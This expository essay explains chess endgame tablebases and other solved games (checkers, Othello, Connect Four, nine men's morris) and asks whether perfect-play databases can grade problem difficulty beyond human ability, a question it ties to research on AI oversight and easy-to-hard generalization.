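# Solved games and endgame tablebases as a measure of difficulty beyond human ability

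## The problem of grading tasks that no person can do

An endgame tablebase is a database that lists the result of best play by both sides, a win for one side or a draw, for every chess position with a given small set of pieces. Programmers compute it backwards from finished positions, so its entries follow from the rules of chess and don't depend on a strong player's judgement. Chess endgames are one example of a solved game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, names nine men's morris, awari and checkers as others, though some solutions are more complete than others. Chess tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces, including kings. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, written by revoof for the free chess site Lichess, puts the number of legal seven-piece positions at 423,836,835,667,331. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial eight-piece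 table that covers about 1.3% of the legal eight-piece positions. Nobody has solved the full game, which starts with 32 pieces.

Solved games are useful for studying difficulty because the right answers are on file, including answers that no person could find. Take a position in which White has a king on f6, a queen on g7 and a pawn on g6, Black has a king on d8, a rook on b3, a bishop on h4 and a knight on b8, and White is to move. Haworth (2013), in *Chess Endgame Records*, lists it as the longest forced checkmate with seven pieces. White wins, but against the best defence the win takes 549 moves. (The count ignores the tournament rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.)

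Haworth also lists a position with a queen and knight against a rook, bishop and knight, in which Black is to move and loses in 545. According to Chessdom's *7 men tablebases*, a news item on the release of the tables, no human player without access to them could win that position against a modern program. It is safe to assume the same of the 549-move win. Human success rates therefore cannot show which of the two is harder, since both are zero. The 549-move win is four moves longer, but Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who has computed many of these tables, doubts that this makes it harder. In an email published in ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), he points out that White spends the first six moves turning the pawn into a knight, and that the real complexity lies in the ending that follows. That ending has the same pieces as the 545-move position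 and slightly fewer moves to go.

The standard statistics of testing run into the same wall. The simplest measure of difficulty is the share of a reference group that gets a problem wrong, which is how *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) grades problems, with language models as the group. Here the share is 100% twice. Item response theory, the method behind many school examinations, is more refined. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used it to grade the questions in six AI benchmarks from the answers of thousands of language models. Each solver gets an ability θ and each problem a difficulty β, and the chance of a correct answer is

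1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)).

The computer then looks for the values that best fit the record of right and wrong answers. For a problem that everybody fails, a larger β always fits better, so the best-fitting β is infinite. Kordi and colleagues use a Bayesian version that keeps the estimates finite, but in principle it still gives the same grade to any two problems that the same solvers tried and all failed.

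### The vocabulary, on a tic-tac-toe board

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check by hand, and the same terms apply to chess. A position is the arrangement on the board and whose turn it is. A ply is one move by one player. A chess "move" is normally two plies, one for each side, but the 549-move win lasts 1,097 plies because Black has no reply to White's last move. In perfect play, each side always gets the best result it can force. The game value of a position, also called its minimax value, is the result under perfect play. For the empty tic-tac-toe board, it is a draw.

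A blunder is a move that worsens the game value for the player who makes it. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) define the blunder potential of a position as the share of legal moves that are blunders. If X opens a game of tic-tac-toe in a corner, O has eight free squares. The centre keeps the draw and the other seven lose, so the blunder potential is 7/8. Chess players call a move like the centre here the only move. If X opens in the centre, the four corners keep the draw for O and the four edges lose, so the blunder potential is 4/8. X's first move cannot be a blunder, because all nine squares keep the draw.

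A chess ending is named by a string of letters for its pieces, with K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop, N for knight and P for pawn. The second K marks where the other side's pieces begin, so KQKR is king and queen against king and rook. The 549-move win is a KQPKRBN position, and the 545-move win is a KQNKRBN position.

Ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the people or programs under test. A tablebase supplies it, but a chess engine, however strong, does not. Anderson and colleagues explain that an engine may rate one move above another even when both lead to the same result, which makes it hard to call the lower-rated move an error. A study that counts departures from the engine's choice therefore measures both the player's mistakes and the engine's biases.

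### Why AI researchers want such a scale

An overseer is the person or weaker model that must judge a stronger system's work. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that researchers have proposed supervision of strong AI systems by weaker ones as a key way to control future superintelligent systems. This is difficult because overseers can label easy problems reliably but label hard ones badly or not at all. One hope is easy-to-hard generalization, where a model does well on hard problems after training or supervision on easy ones only.

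Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the answers conflict. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models either easy or hard examples and tested them on hard questions. Their yardstick was

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised),

where each term is the accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, hard examples or none. A model that scored 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones would have recovered 80% of the gap. The actual figure was usually between 70% and 100%. It fell when the jump was large: on college-level science questions, one model recovered 74% of the gap with 8th-grade examples and 57% with 3rd-grade ones.

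Kordi and colleagues got a less encouraging result. They sorted each benchmark into ten bands of difficulty, trained models on one band at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring bands and less on more distant ones, and it sometimes made models perform worse than they did without it.

Part of the disagreement may come from how each team measured difficulty. Hase and colleagues graded their questions mostly by human standards such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues graded theirs by which questions language models get wrong, and found that the human standards mostly matched this order poorly. The teams also used different models and training methods, so the measures can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also found that their models were less accurate on questions that people rate as harder. But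 it is difficult to say what the experiments disagree about when each team defines "hard" differently.

Research in this area often measures difficulty by human standards. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) separates easy from hard competition mathematics problems using the five difficulty levels that come with the dataset. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) includes a test on chess puzzles, and even there it measures difficulty by Elo score, a rating that reflects how human players fare against the puzzle. The paper warns that puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa.

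Missing answers are a separate problem. Hase and colleagues needed correct labels to score their models, so they could only use questions that people had already labelled reliably. They acknowledge that their results may not extend to problems that people can almost never label, however much effort they spend, such as open scientific questions, even though the research is meant for those problems. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "post-comprehension regime" for the situation in which people can no longer write or check questions at the frontier. Difficulty labels also lose their meaning in this regime, because nobody can tell a hard question from a badly posed one. The paper proposes letting models criticise each other's answers and inferring difficulty from which models win, but this again measures difficulty relative to the models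 that took part.

A tablebase solves the labelling problem, but only for the positions it covers. It gives the right answer for a KQNKRBN position that no person could win and for a KQK position that a beginner can learn to win, but it doesn't record how difficult either one is.

### Five tests for a difficulty scale

Five requirements for a satisfactory scale seem reasonable. A scale can meet some of them and fail others.

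1. The definition mentions no solver. This is what solver-independent difficulty means: the problem itself fixes the grade, whoever attempts it. Many people believe that such a thing exists. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide for people who write tests for AI agents, asserts that "there is a true measure of difficulty" and then takes what human experts find hard as a reasonable starting point.

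2. The scale is exact. Two people who compute the grade of a problem get the same number, with no sampling error and no judgement calls.

3. It covers problems above human ability, and puts them in an order. "Too hard for everyone" is a single grade, and the 545-move and 549-move positions would share it.

4. It predicts the errors of very different solvers. This is demanding, because people and machines fail in different places. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports the average accuracy of 23 language models on small tasks that behavioural economists use to make people exert effort. The models scored 100% on addition and 27.2% on counting zeros, which is tedious for a person but hardly difficult. Even the units differ. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the time that strong human solvers need for a problem with the amount of text a model must generate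 to get it right, and treats the two as separate views of difficulty with no common unit.

5. A given value means the same thing across problem types. A grade of 30 in a rook ending should be about as hard as a grade of 30 in a pawn ending, and ideally as a 30 in some other game. The number of reasoning steps in a solution is a cautionary case. Kordi and colleagues found that it had a rank correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for language models on grade-school word problems, and of −0.08 on competition mathematics.

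The first three requirements are easy to meet. Sorting all seven-piece positions alphabetically by some written code for the board gives an order that is defined without reference to any solver, is exact and reaches far above human ability. But this order is worthless as a measure of difficulty, because a useful scale predicts who will fail and where. A scale defined without solvers has no built-in reason to do that, so somebody has to check it against real solvers.

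### Two candidates

Solved games suggest two measures. One is the distance to a forced win, which is the number of plies or moves the winning side needs when both sides play perfectly. In the tic-tac-toe game where X opened in a corner and O missed the centre, X can complete a line in five plies, whichever of the seven wrong squares O chose. Distance is defined without reference to any particular player, and a tablebase can store it exactly for a win of any length, so for won positions it meets the first three requirements. Drawn positions have no such distance. Distance can also be counted in more than one way, as Bourzutschky's complaint about the pawn shows.

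*Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* (2025), a proposal for ordering the training data of language models, holds that the number of reasoning steps captures difficulty "in its purest form". In a game, the closest equivalent is the distance to a win. This distance may be a poor measure of difficulty, because a long win is hard at a given moment only if the player can easily go wrong at that moment, which its length does not measure. In a 549-move win, for example, White can waste a move and still win slightly later.

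The other measure is the error rate against perfect play, which is the share of a player's moves that are blunders. It captures failure directly and works better than a count of wins on very hard positions. Nobody would win the 549-move position, but players would keep the win for some moves before losing it, and one can measure and compare how often they keep it.

But an error rate has to be measured on particular players. Anderson and colleagues took positions with at most six pieces from two large collections of games, one by amateurs on an internet chess server and one by the strongest players in international tournaments, and used a tablebase to mark every move as a blunder or not. These labels are exact and do not depend on who is playing, but the difficulty estimated from them is inexact and does depend on the players. Where half of the legal moves are blunders, the fitted curves put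 the blunder rate at about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the tournament players. In several common positions, the higher-rated amateurs blundered more often than the lower-rated ones, so a position can be harder for better players.

Blunder potential can be calculated from a tablebase without watching any games, but it is still an error rate, that of a player who picks legal moves at random. When O replies to a corner opening in tic-tac-toe, this player fails seven times in eight, while an adult who knows the game almost never does. The number is exact because it is always based on the same very weak solver. We would need data to tell whether it ranks positions by how hard people, engines or neural networks find them.

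## How a perfect-play database is computed and checked

Distance and blunder potential both come from a tablebase, so they are only as reliable as its entries. A backward computation called retrograde analysis produces those entries. The mathematician Richard Bellman proposed this method for chess and checkers in 1965. Hurd and Haworth, in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* (2010), trace the first chess tables built by computer to Thomas Ströhlein's 1970 doctoral thesis.

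The method works for any game with two players, a finite number of positions, no chance and no hidden information.

1. List every position, including whose turn it is.
2. Mark the finished positions. In chess, a player who is in checkmate has lost.
3. Mark a position as won for the player to move if at least one move reaches a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. Mark a position as lost for the player to move if every move reaches a position that is won for the opponent.
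5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a pass marks nothing new, and call everything left over a draw.

If each pass relies only on marks from earlier passes, the number of the pass that marks a position is also its distance from the end, in plies. The winner wants to finish quickly and the loser wants to hold out, so the distance d of a position follows from the positions one move away:

won position: d = 1 + the smallest d among the lost positions it can reach

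lost position: d = 1 + the largest d among all the positions it can reach

### A worked example with stones

Two players take turns removing 1, 2 or 3 stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The rules are the same for both players, so the number of stones left fully describes a position.

| Stones left | Result for the player to move | Distance in plies | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
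| 0 | loss | 0 | the opponent has just taken the last stone |
| 1 | win | 1 | take 1, leaving 0 |
| 2 | win | 1 | take 2, leaving 0 |
| 3 | win | 1 | take 3, leaving 0 |
| 4 | loss | 2 | every move leaves 1, 2 or 3 |
| 5 | win | 3 | take 1, leaving 4 |
| 6 | win | 3 | take 2, leaving 4 |
| 7 | win | 3 | take 3, leaving 4 |
| 8 | loss | 4 | every move leaves 5, 6 or 7 |

The first pass marks 1, 2 and 3 as won. The second marks 4 as lost, the third marks 5, 6 and 7 as won, and the fourth marks 8 as lost. A fifth pass marks nothing new, so the computation ends. The table also shows that a player wins by always leaving a multiple of four. With 1,001 stones the win takes 501 plies, but anyone who knows this rule can play it perfectly.

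This game has no draws, because the stones run out. Suppose a player may also pass. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 are still won in one ply, but the program can no longer mark 4 as lost, because the player can pass and hand the same four stones to the opponent. On its second run through the positions, the program therefore marks nothing and stops. Every pile of four or more is a draw, in which both players pass forever. Similarly, in most drawn chess positions the player to move has no winning move but can always reach another unmarked position, so the game never has to end.

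Stalemate is another kind of draw, in which a player has no legal move but is not in check. It needs special treatment because "every move loses" is trivially true of a player who has no moves, so step 4, read literally, would mark it as a loss. Hurd's definition of a win in *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* (2005) explicitly excludes such positions.

Re-examining every position on every pass would be very slow. *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* (2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to take the positions marked in the latest pass and find the positions that could have led to them. If the winner is to move in such an earlier position, the program can mark it at once, because one winning move is enough. If the loser is to move, the program must first check that all the other moves lose too.

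### Why the tables have an order

Chess programmers compute a separate table for each combination of pieces. The tables depend on each other because a capture moves the game from one table to another. A KQKR position can become KQK or KRK, for example, so the program has to solve those endings first. A promotion leaves the number of pieces unchanged but removes a pawn. Programmers therefore start with the fewest pieces and, for each number of pieces, solve the endings without pawns first, then those with one pawn, then two, and so on.

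In 1987 a team led by Jaap van den Herik tried to get around this order when computing a six-piece ending, rook and pawn against bishop and pawn. They used hand-written chess rules in place of the smaller tables that didn't exist yet. Hurd and Haworth report that another researcher found faults in both the rules and the results.

Captures also make it harder to decide when the program can stop. In KQRK, an easy win with queen and rook against a bare king, Hurd found that White never needs more than six moves to give mate when it is White's turn. When it is Black's turn, White can need 16, because Black may be able to take the queen, and mating with just a king and rook can take that long. A program that stopped when it found no new wins with White to move would label some of these positions as draws. It has to continue at least as far as the longest win it could carry over from a smaller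 table.

A pawn that reaches the far side of the board may become a queen, rook, bishop or knight. Players nearly always choose the queen, but a database that ignored the other promotions would have some wrong entries. Including them adds a lot of work. In an example from Lichess, promotions from KRPPPKRP can lead to 175 different eight-piece endings, but to only 8 if every pawn becomes a queen.

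The 549-move win, which includes a promotion to a knight on move six, shows how such an error can spread to earlier positions. *Chess Endgame News* (Haworth, 2013) marks each of White's first six moves as absolutely unique, meaning that no other move keeps the win. A program that allowed promotion only to a queen would therefore find no win at move six. Working backward, it would also find no win at move five, and so on to the start, so the table would not show the position as a win. A milder error did occur in an early table for KQPKQ. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of these tables, warned that his original version was correct only without promotions to lesser pieces. According to Hurd and Haworth, Lewis Stiller later found an apparent error in it and traced it to this cause.

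### Symmetry and compression

Without pawns, rotating or mirroring a position doesn't change the result, so the program only needs the positions in which one chosen king stands on one of ten squares, instead of all 64. Pawns move in only one direction, so with a pawn on the board, the left-right mirror image is the only symmetry left. Swapping identical pieces, such as two white knights, also gives the same position. With four white knights and two black rooks, this shrinks the table by a factor of 4! × 2! = 48.

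Compression further reduces the size of the tables. Some endings are so one-sided that their compressed results take up almost no space. In the forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (2026), Ronald de Man, who wrote the generator for the widely used Syzygy tables and posts as syzygy, gives file sizes for six knights against a bare king. The results take up 46 megabytes and the distances 1.64 gigabytes. Compression can also save space on entries that nobody needs to look up. In KNNNNKRR with White to move, 97 billion of the 222 billion draws allow a capture that draws at once. A chess program can discover this by trying the captures, so the compressor may store a loss there instead of a draw if that makes the file smaller.

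The complete seven-piece Syzygy set takes up 18.4 terabytes. revoof calculates that this is about 0.35 bits per position, including distances. Storing only win, draw or loss without compression would take about 1.6 bits per position.

### How much of chess the tables cover

| Set | Legal positions | State | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| six pieces | 3.8 × 10¹² | complete | 160 GB |
| seven pieces | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | complete since 2018 | 18.4 TB |
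| eight pieces, op1 subset | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | available since 2025 | 69 TB |
| all eight-piece positions | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | a few tables | 1.5 to 2 PB (estimate) |

The seven-piece set took exactly five months to compute, partly on a machine with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. There are about ninety times as many positions with eight pieces. *Tablebase suggestion* (syzygy, 2026) quotes a post in which Kirill Kryukov counts 87 trillion legal positions in the largest single eight-piece ending, KRBNPKBN. That is a fifth as many as in the whole seven-piece set.

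Marc Bourzutschky and the programmer Niklas Fiekas avoided most of this work by choosing a subset that they could solve by itself. Their op1 tables cover eight-piece positions with at least one opposing pair, meaning a white pawn and a black pawn in each other's way on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position whose value is already known. They therefore needed only the seven-piece tables to solve endings with an opposing pair and no other pawns. They could then add more pawns one at a time, because when an extra pawn promotes, the pair remains and the resulting position is in an earlier op1 table. The restriction also makes each table much smaller. Two unrestricted pawns can be placed in 48 × 47 = 2,256 ways, but an opposing pair can be placed in only 120, with 15 on each of the eight files. Bourzutschky and Fiekas left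 out endings in which one side has only a king and one pawn.

This subset is small, but it contains about half of the eight-piece positions that players reach in practice. A plausible reason, according to Lichess, is that the game starts with eight pairs of opposing pawns and at least one pair often survives. One op1 position comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. It took about thirty years to establish that Black's only drawing move there was bishop to h1, which anyone can now look up.

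In May 2026 de Man announced a new generator that can in principle produce every eight-piece table on a powerful home computer with plenty of disk space. It solved KNNNNKRR in 5 hours and 40 minutes, but that table is small because it has identical pieces. De Man estimated that the largest tables without pawns would take about 12 days each and the largest with one pawn about a month. There are 2,520 eight-piece tables, 792 of them with exactly one pawn, and he estimated that generating them all on a single machine would take "many decades" (Koistinen and syzygy, 2026). In the same thread, Urban Koistinen, another programmer, said he planned to attempt the calculation himself on about 150 hard disks, recording only who wins. De Man does not expect a full set before the end of 2030, and he thinks the real problem is finding somebody to host two petabytes of data.

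Databases that cover only a subset of endings can include more pieces. Bourzutschky and Fiekas have solved some nine-piece endings that contain two pairs of opposing pawns and no other pawns. One of these endings occurred in a 2012 game between Magnus Carlsen and Levon Aronian. White was winning, but according to Lichess both players and a commentator missed a couple of things.

### How far to trust the entries

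Nobody can check a 500-move win by hand. The most direct test is to have a second program compare every entry in the finished table with the entries one move away. In the stone game, "5 stones, win in 3" passes if some move reaches a loss in 2 and no move reaches a quicker loss. If all entries pass, the table must be right. A false entry would need another false entry closer to the end of the game to support it, and this chain would have to stop at a finished position, where the rules decide the result.

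This argument assumes that the checking program implements the rules correctly. Eugene Nalimov, whose tables were the standard before Syzygy, checked each table with a separate program, but Hurd and Haworth note that it shared 80% of its code with the generator. A misunderstanding of the rules in the shared code would go unnoticed. When Hurd and Haworth wrote, nobody had found an error in Nalimov's tables. For all endings with up to five pieces, the tables also contained exactly as many mutual zugzwangs (positions where whichever side has to move would be better off passing) as a set by Christoph Wirth. Haworth prefers the arrangement used for the tables of Yakov Konoval, Bourzutschky's collaborator, where the generator and checker shared no code.

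Most of the errors that Hurd and Haworth collected came from rare cases and from the boundaries between tables. The worst was the "KNNK bug". Two knights cannot force mate against a bare king, but the king can blunder into one, so a few checkmates exist. Hurd's table lists them in 240 of 13.7 million entries with Black to move. A generator called FEG failed to record such checkmates in endings where no win takes longer than one move, which made seven four-piece tables wrong. Larger tables copy from smaller ones, so the error spread to 35 five-piece tables and then to many six-piece tables that Bourzutschky had made, until he spotted it. Checking one ending in isolation can miss an error inherited from a smaller table.

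Wirth's software assumed that the winner always makes the capture that ends a phase of the game, so some distances in his tables were one ply too long. This error is a problem for anyone using distance as an exact scale, though it matters little to a chess player.

Comparing the results of independent programs has exposed errors that their programmers had missed. When Jonathan Schaeffer's team compared their checkers tables with another group's, they found mistakes in both sets. Schaeffer's team also ran into faulty compilers, processors, memory and disks. A program can still get wrong answers from a correct table if it reads the table incorrectly. The checkers program KingsRow lost a game it could have drawn at the 2002 computer world championship for this reason, which ended its chance of winning the title.

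De Man's new eight-piece tables have been compared in the same way. His statistics match Bourzutschky's for KNNNNKRR but not for KNNNNNKQ, five knights against a queen. There, De Man found 459 fewer wins with White to move, out of 99.65 billion, and 2,279 fewer losses with Black to move, out of 64.59 billion. The two programs agree on the number of legal positions and the number of winning captures with White to move. De Man called the mismatch "very annoying" and did not explain it. Either at least one table has wrong entries, or the programs treat some rare case differently.

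The larger gap is one position in 28 million. Even if all of these entries were wrong, they could hardly affect a blunder rate measured over thousands of moves. They are more likely to affect a claim about a single position, such as a record for the longest win. Matching totals are not conclusive either, because two tables can contain the same number of wins but disagree about which positions are wins.

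Small bugs can also survive for years in software that many people use. De Man describes one in his own Syzygy generator (syzygy, 2026, *endgame table generation*). The generator stores a value for positions that have both a winning pawn move and an immediate mate, although the format calls for none. Players still get correct answers from the tables, which is probably why nobody had noticed.

The strongest guarantee is a mathematical proof. Hurd translated the rules of chess, without pawns or castling, into formal logic. He then derived the tables from those rules with a theorem prover, a program that accepts only valid steps of reasoning. The derivation took 82.7 million elementary steps and about five hours on an ordinary computer of the time. It covered every pawnless ending with up to four pieces, and the numbers agreed with Nalimov's. *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* instead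 proves that the generating program itself is correct for a whole class of games. It applies the method to an old Roman board game in which three hunters try to trap a bear, and estimates that the approach in its current form is probably not feasible for chess beyond four pieces.

These proofs cover only a tiny part of the tables that researchers use. They also leave out pawns, and therefore promotion, which has caused errors before. Confidence in the seven-piece tables rests on consistency checks, comparisons between programs and years of heavy use. This evidence seems good enough for statistics on human or machine errors, though it is weaker than proof.

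A correct table can still be based on slightly different rules from those a player faces. All the standard tables exclude castling. This hardly matters in practice, because castling rights have never lasted until move 49 of a game, according to the chess writer Tim Krabbé, whom Hurd and Haworth cite. But it makes the tables useless for a few composed problems. Some tables also leave out the fifty-move rule, so they include wins that a tournament player could not claim.

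The tables include positions that could never arise in a game. In the thread on his new generator, de Man posted the longest win for the knights in KNNNNKRR, and a reader pointed out that two knights were giving check at the same time, which no single move can bring about. De Man had noticed this too, but he kept such positions so that he could still compare his totals with Bourzutschky's. The recorded values correctly give the result if play starts from these positions. But a researcher who picks positions at random from a table will get some of them, and should remove them before using the sample to study how people play.

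## How much of a game each kind of solution settles

Retrograde analysis gives every position in a table its exact value, but for most games a table covering the whole game would be far too big. Researchers have still solved several games, because "solved" can mean anything from knowing who wins with perfect play to knowing the value of every position. This difference matters for a study of errors, because we can call a move a blunder only if we know the game value before and after it.

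### Knowing only who wins: Hex

An ultra-weak solution gives only the game value of the starting position. The usual example is Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite sides. Hex has no draws, because a full board always connects exactly one player's sides.

In Hex, the first player has a winning strategy. Suppose the second player had one instead. The first player could put a stone anywhere, ignore it, and answer the opponent's moves with that same strategy. If the strategy called for the cell under the ignored stone, the first player could put a stone on any other empty cell and ignore that one instead. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win as well. Both players cannot win, so the second player has no winning strategy. Since Hex has no draws, the first player must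 have one.

This strategy-stealing argument proves the result of only one position, the empty board. It doesn't produce a winning move or identify any move as a blunder. On large boards nobody knows a winning strategy, as Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) note in *Checkers Is Solved*.

### A strategy from the starting position: checkers and Othello

A weak solution gives the value of the starting position and a strategy that secures this value against any reply. Schaeffer's team, which started work in 1989, found a weak solution for checkers and showed that the game is a draw.

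Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. The team estimated that a table of all of them would take up around 10¹⁸ bytes even with excellent compression, and that a forward search from the start would have to examine roughly 10²¹ positions even under very optimistic assumptions. They therefore combined the two methods. They used retrograde analysis to find the value of all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces, and compressed the results into 237 gigabytes. Captures are compulsory, so pieces leave the board quickly and a forward search soon reaches positions already in the databases.

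One program managed the forward search, keeping a tree of the lines of play that the proof still needed and sending positions to other programs to settle. Chinook, which by 1996 was much stronger than any human player, tried each position first, for about 15 seconds. If it found no proof, a second program tried for 100 seconds. For each position, this second program tracked the smallest number of further positions it would have to examine to prove a result. That number doesn't depend on human players, but it measures the difficulty of proving a result rather than of choosing a move. The forward search examined about 10¹⁴ positions in total.

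The number is so small because a proof can skip most moves. To show that a player can draw, a program needs only one good move at each of that player's turns, but it must consider every reply by the opponent. If every position has b moves and the search goes d plies deep, the program examines about b^(d/2) positions in the best case, instead of about b^d. For ten moves per position and ten plies, that is 100,000 positions instead of 10 billion.

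A proof can skip most of the blunders. In tic-tac-toe, if X opens in a corner, only the centre keeps the draw for O. A drawing strategy for O includes the centre move and needs no entry for the seven losing replies. A drawing strategy for X must answer all eight replies, but it only has to ensure that X doesn't lose. If O blunders, X may miss the win and still follow a valid weak solution, because the value of the empty board is a draw. The solution can therefore label all eight replies "X does not lose", although seven of them are blunders.

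In checkers, this gap appears on the first move. Black moves first and has seven options. The published proof shows that one of them draws (from square 9 to square 13, in the usual numbering) and that the other six don't win. It doesn't establish whether any of the six is a losing mistake, because the value of the game is a draw either way. The team solved some other openings that they left out of the paper, but they warn that after a losing mistake, the proof tree may not show how to win.

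The checkers databases give the value of every position with ten or fewer pieces. A game starts with 24, so 14 must be captured before the databases apply. They cover about one checkers position in 13 million. The stored part of the proof adds only about ten million positions, some with just an upper or lower limit on their value. A tester would have to run a new search for any other position, and that search might not finish. The databases also don't record how many moves a win takes.

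Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a computing error 40 plies into the game would almost certainly not change the final result. This is a reasonable defence of the draw, but the position with the error would still be labelled wrongly, which matters to anyone using the labels of individual positions.

Othello is much larger, with about 10²⁸ positions on the standard 8×8 board. Players place discs and flip the opposing discs that they enclose, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) showed that this game is also a draw. The calculation started from all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting mirror images and rotations as one position. Edax, a strong Othello program, estimated the value of each. Takizawa then picked 2,587 positions whose estimates, if correct, would be enough to prove the draw. Checking these estimates required solving 1,505,367,525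 positions with 36 empty squares, and all 2,587 turned out to be right. Much of the computing time went into positions where one side was clearly ahead, because even obvious wins had to be proved.

Takizawa had modified Edax for the calculation, so an error in the changes could have affected the result. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, reviewed and approved the modified code but did not rerun the calculation. In the forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)*, Delorme (2023) adds that he had tested the original program on thousands of positions and was "pretty sure its endgame solver is correct". Takizawa published the programs and raw results, so other people can recompute any part.

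Takizawa's program never loses from the starting position, but it isn't guaranteed to exploit an opponent's blunder. Identifying early blunders still takes a lot of computation. Positions missing from the solution are easier to evaluate late in an Othello game, because almost every turn fills a square and few moves remain to search. The Computational Complexity blog post *Othello. Solved* (2023) describes a 1980s program that could play perfectly from 14 moves before the end on an early IBM PC.

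### Every position: Connect Four

A strong solution gives the value of every position that legal play can reach, however badly both sides have played. It therefore also gives the value of every move in every game.

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. James Allen solved the game in 1988 by describing winning strategies. Victor Allis published an independent solution 15 days later, based on knowledge about the game rather than a complete search. In the 1990s John Tromp stored the value of every position after eight plies. This was in practice a strong solution, because a program can solve any later position by search within seconds.

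In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) computed a table of every position, which had seemed out of reach, in 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 gigabytes of memory. The table covers 4,531,985,219,092 positions in 89.6 gigabytes, or about 0.16 bits per position. It is this small because the program uses binary decision diagrams, which represent a whole set of positions as a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the board and store any repeated part of the series only once. The program first worked forward to find the set of positions that can occur after each ply, up to the full board at ply 42. It then worked backward and divided each set into wins, draws and losses. Describing the board with 50 yes-or-no variables instead of 85 made the sets small enough to fit into memory.

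Such a table adds information from the first move on. By Böck's counts, one of the seven possible openings wins, two draw and four lose. The centre column is therefore the first player's only winning move, and the blunder potential is 6/7.

The table records whether each position is a win, draw or loss, but not how many moves remain. A player can still use it to win Connect Four by always choosing a move that keeps the win, because every move fills a cell and the game must end. A program can also find the number of moves remaining by search. When the winning side is to move, it looks up the result of each possible move, discards those that give up the win, and searches the rest for the quickest win. When the losing side is to move, every move loses, so it searches for the one that delays the loss longest. Böck's program used this search to confirm that the first player wins in 41 plies, with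 their last disc. The search took 9.2 seconds with the table and 128 seconds without it.

Searches from early positions are the slowest, so Böck also computed an opening book for all 184,275 positions after eight plies, which took another five hours on 16 cores. Together, the table, the book and the search can give an exact distance for any won or lost position.

Chess tablebases are strong solutions too, though only of the endings that they cover.

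### Every mistake by one player: semi-strong solutions

A strong solution records the result of perfect play from every position, including positions that arise only after both players blunder repeatedly. If one player is a perfect program, most of the results for those positions are unnecessary. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2026) defines a semi-strong solution for this case.

1. In every position, pick one optimal move. If several are equally good, a fixed rule decides between them.
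2. Let one player always make the chosen move and the other make any legal move, and collect all positions that can arise.
3. Swap the roles and add the positions that can arise then.

A game is semi-strongly solved when we know the exact value of every position that can arise while at least one player plays perfectly, along with the perfect player's chosen move wherever it is that player's turn.

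This is enough to measure one player's errors. Every legal move by the free player leads to another position in the collection, no matter how many blunders the player has already made. Each move can therefore be marked as sound or as a blunder, which also gives the blunder potential of every position the free player faces.

Takizawa calculated how many positions this takes for Connect Four and for a smaller version of Othello on a 6×6 board.

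| | 6×6 Othello | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: positions searched | 1.34 billion | 96 million |
| Semi-strong: positions searched | 43.0 billion | 499 million |
| Semi-strong: positions kept in the solution | 97 million | 342 million |
| Strong: all reachable positions | over 4.47 trillion | 4.53 trillion |

The Othello total for the strong solution is incomplete because the count ran out of storage at 25 discs out of 36. In Connect Four, the semi-strong search covered about 9,074 times fewer positions than a strong solution and about five times more than a weak one. The Connect Four figures exclude the work of building Böck's table, which Takizawa used to try the best move first in every position, and the Othello figures exclude the searches that selected the moves. The figures therefore show how few labels are needed, but not how much computation it would take to find them for an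 unsolved game.

The guarantee is limited because the game may leave the collection if the perfect player picks a different move that is just as good, or once both players have made mistakes. A semi-strong solution is therefore suited to testing one player against a particular perfect opponent, and the results may depend on how that opponent chooses among equally good moves. In the Connect Four experiment, for example, the rule for breaking ties favoured columns near the centre.

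### Grading the draws: nine men's morris

Even a strong solution gives the same label to a draw that almost anyone could hold and a draw that most players would lose. An ultra-strong solution adds a strategy that improves the chance of getting more than the game value against an opponent who makes mistakes.

*Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (Gévay and Danner, 2014) presents such strategies for nine men's morris and two related games. In nine men's morris, each player places nine stones on a board of 24 points and then slides them along its lines. Three in a row form a mill, which lets the player remove an opposing stone. A player with only two stones left, or with no legal move, loses. Ralph Gasser had shown in the 1990s that the game is a draw. His program and others like it were hard to beat but rarely won, and even novices often drew against them,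 because the programs chose among drawing moves without regard to how difficult the draw would be for the opponent.

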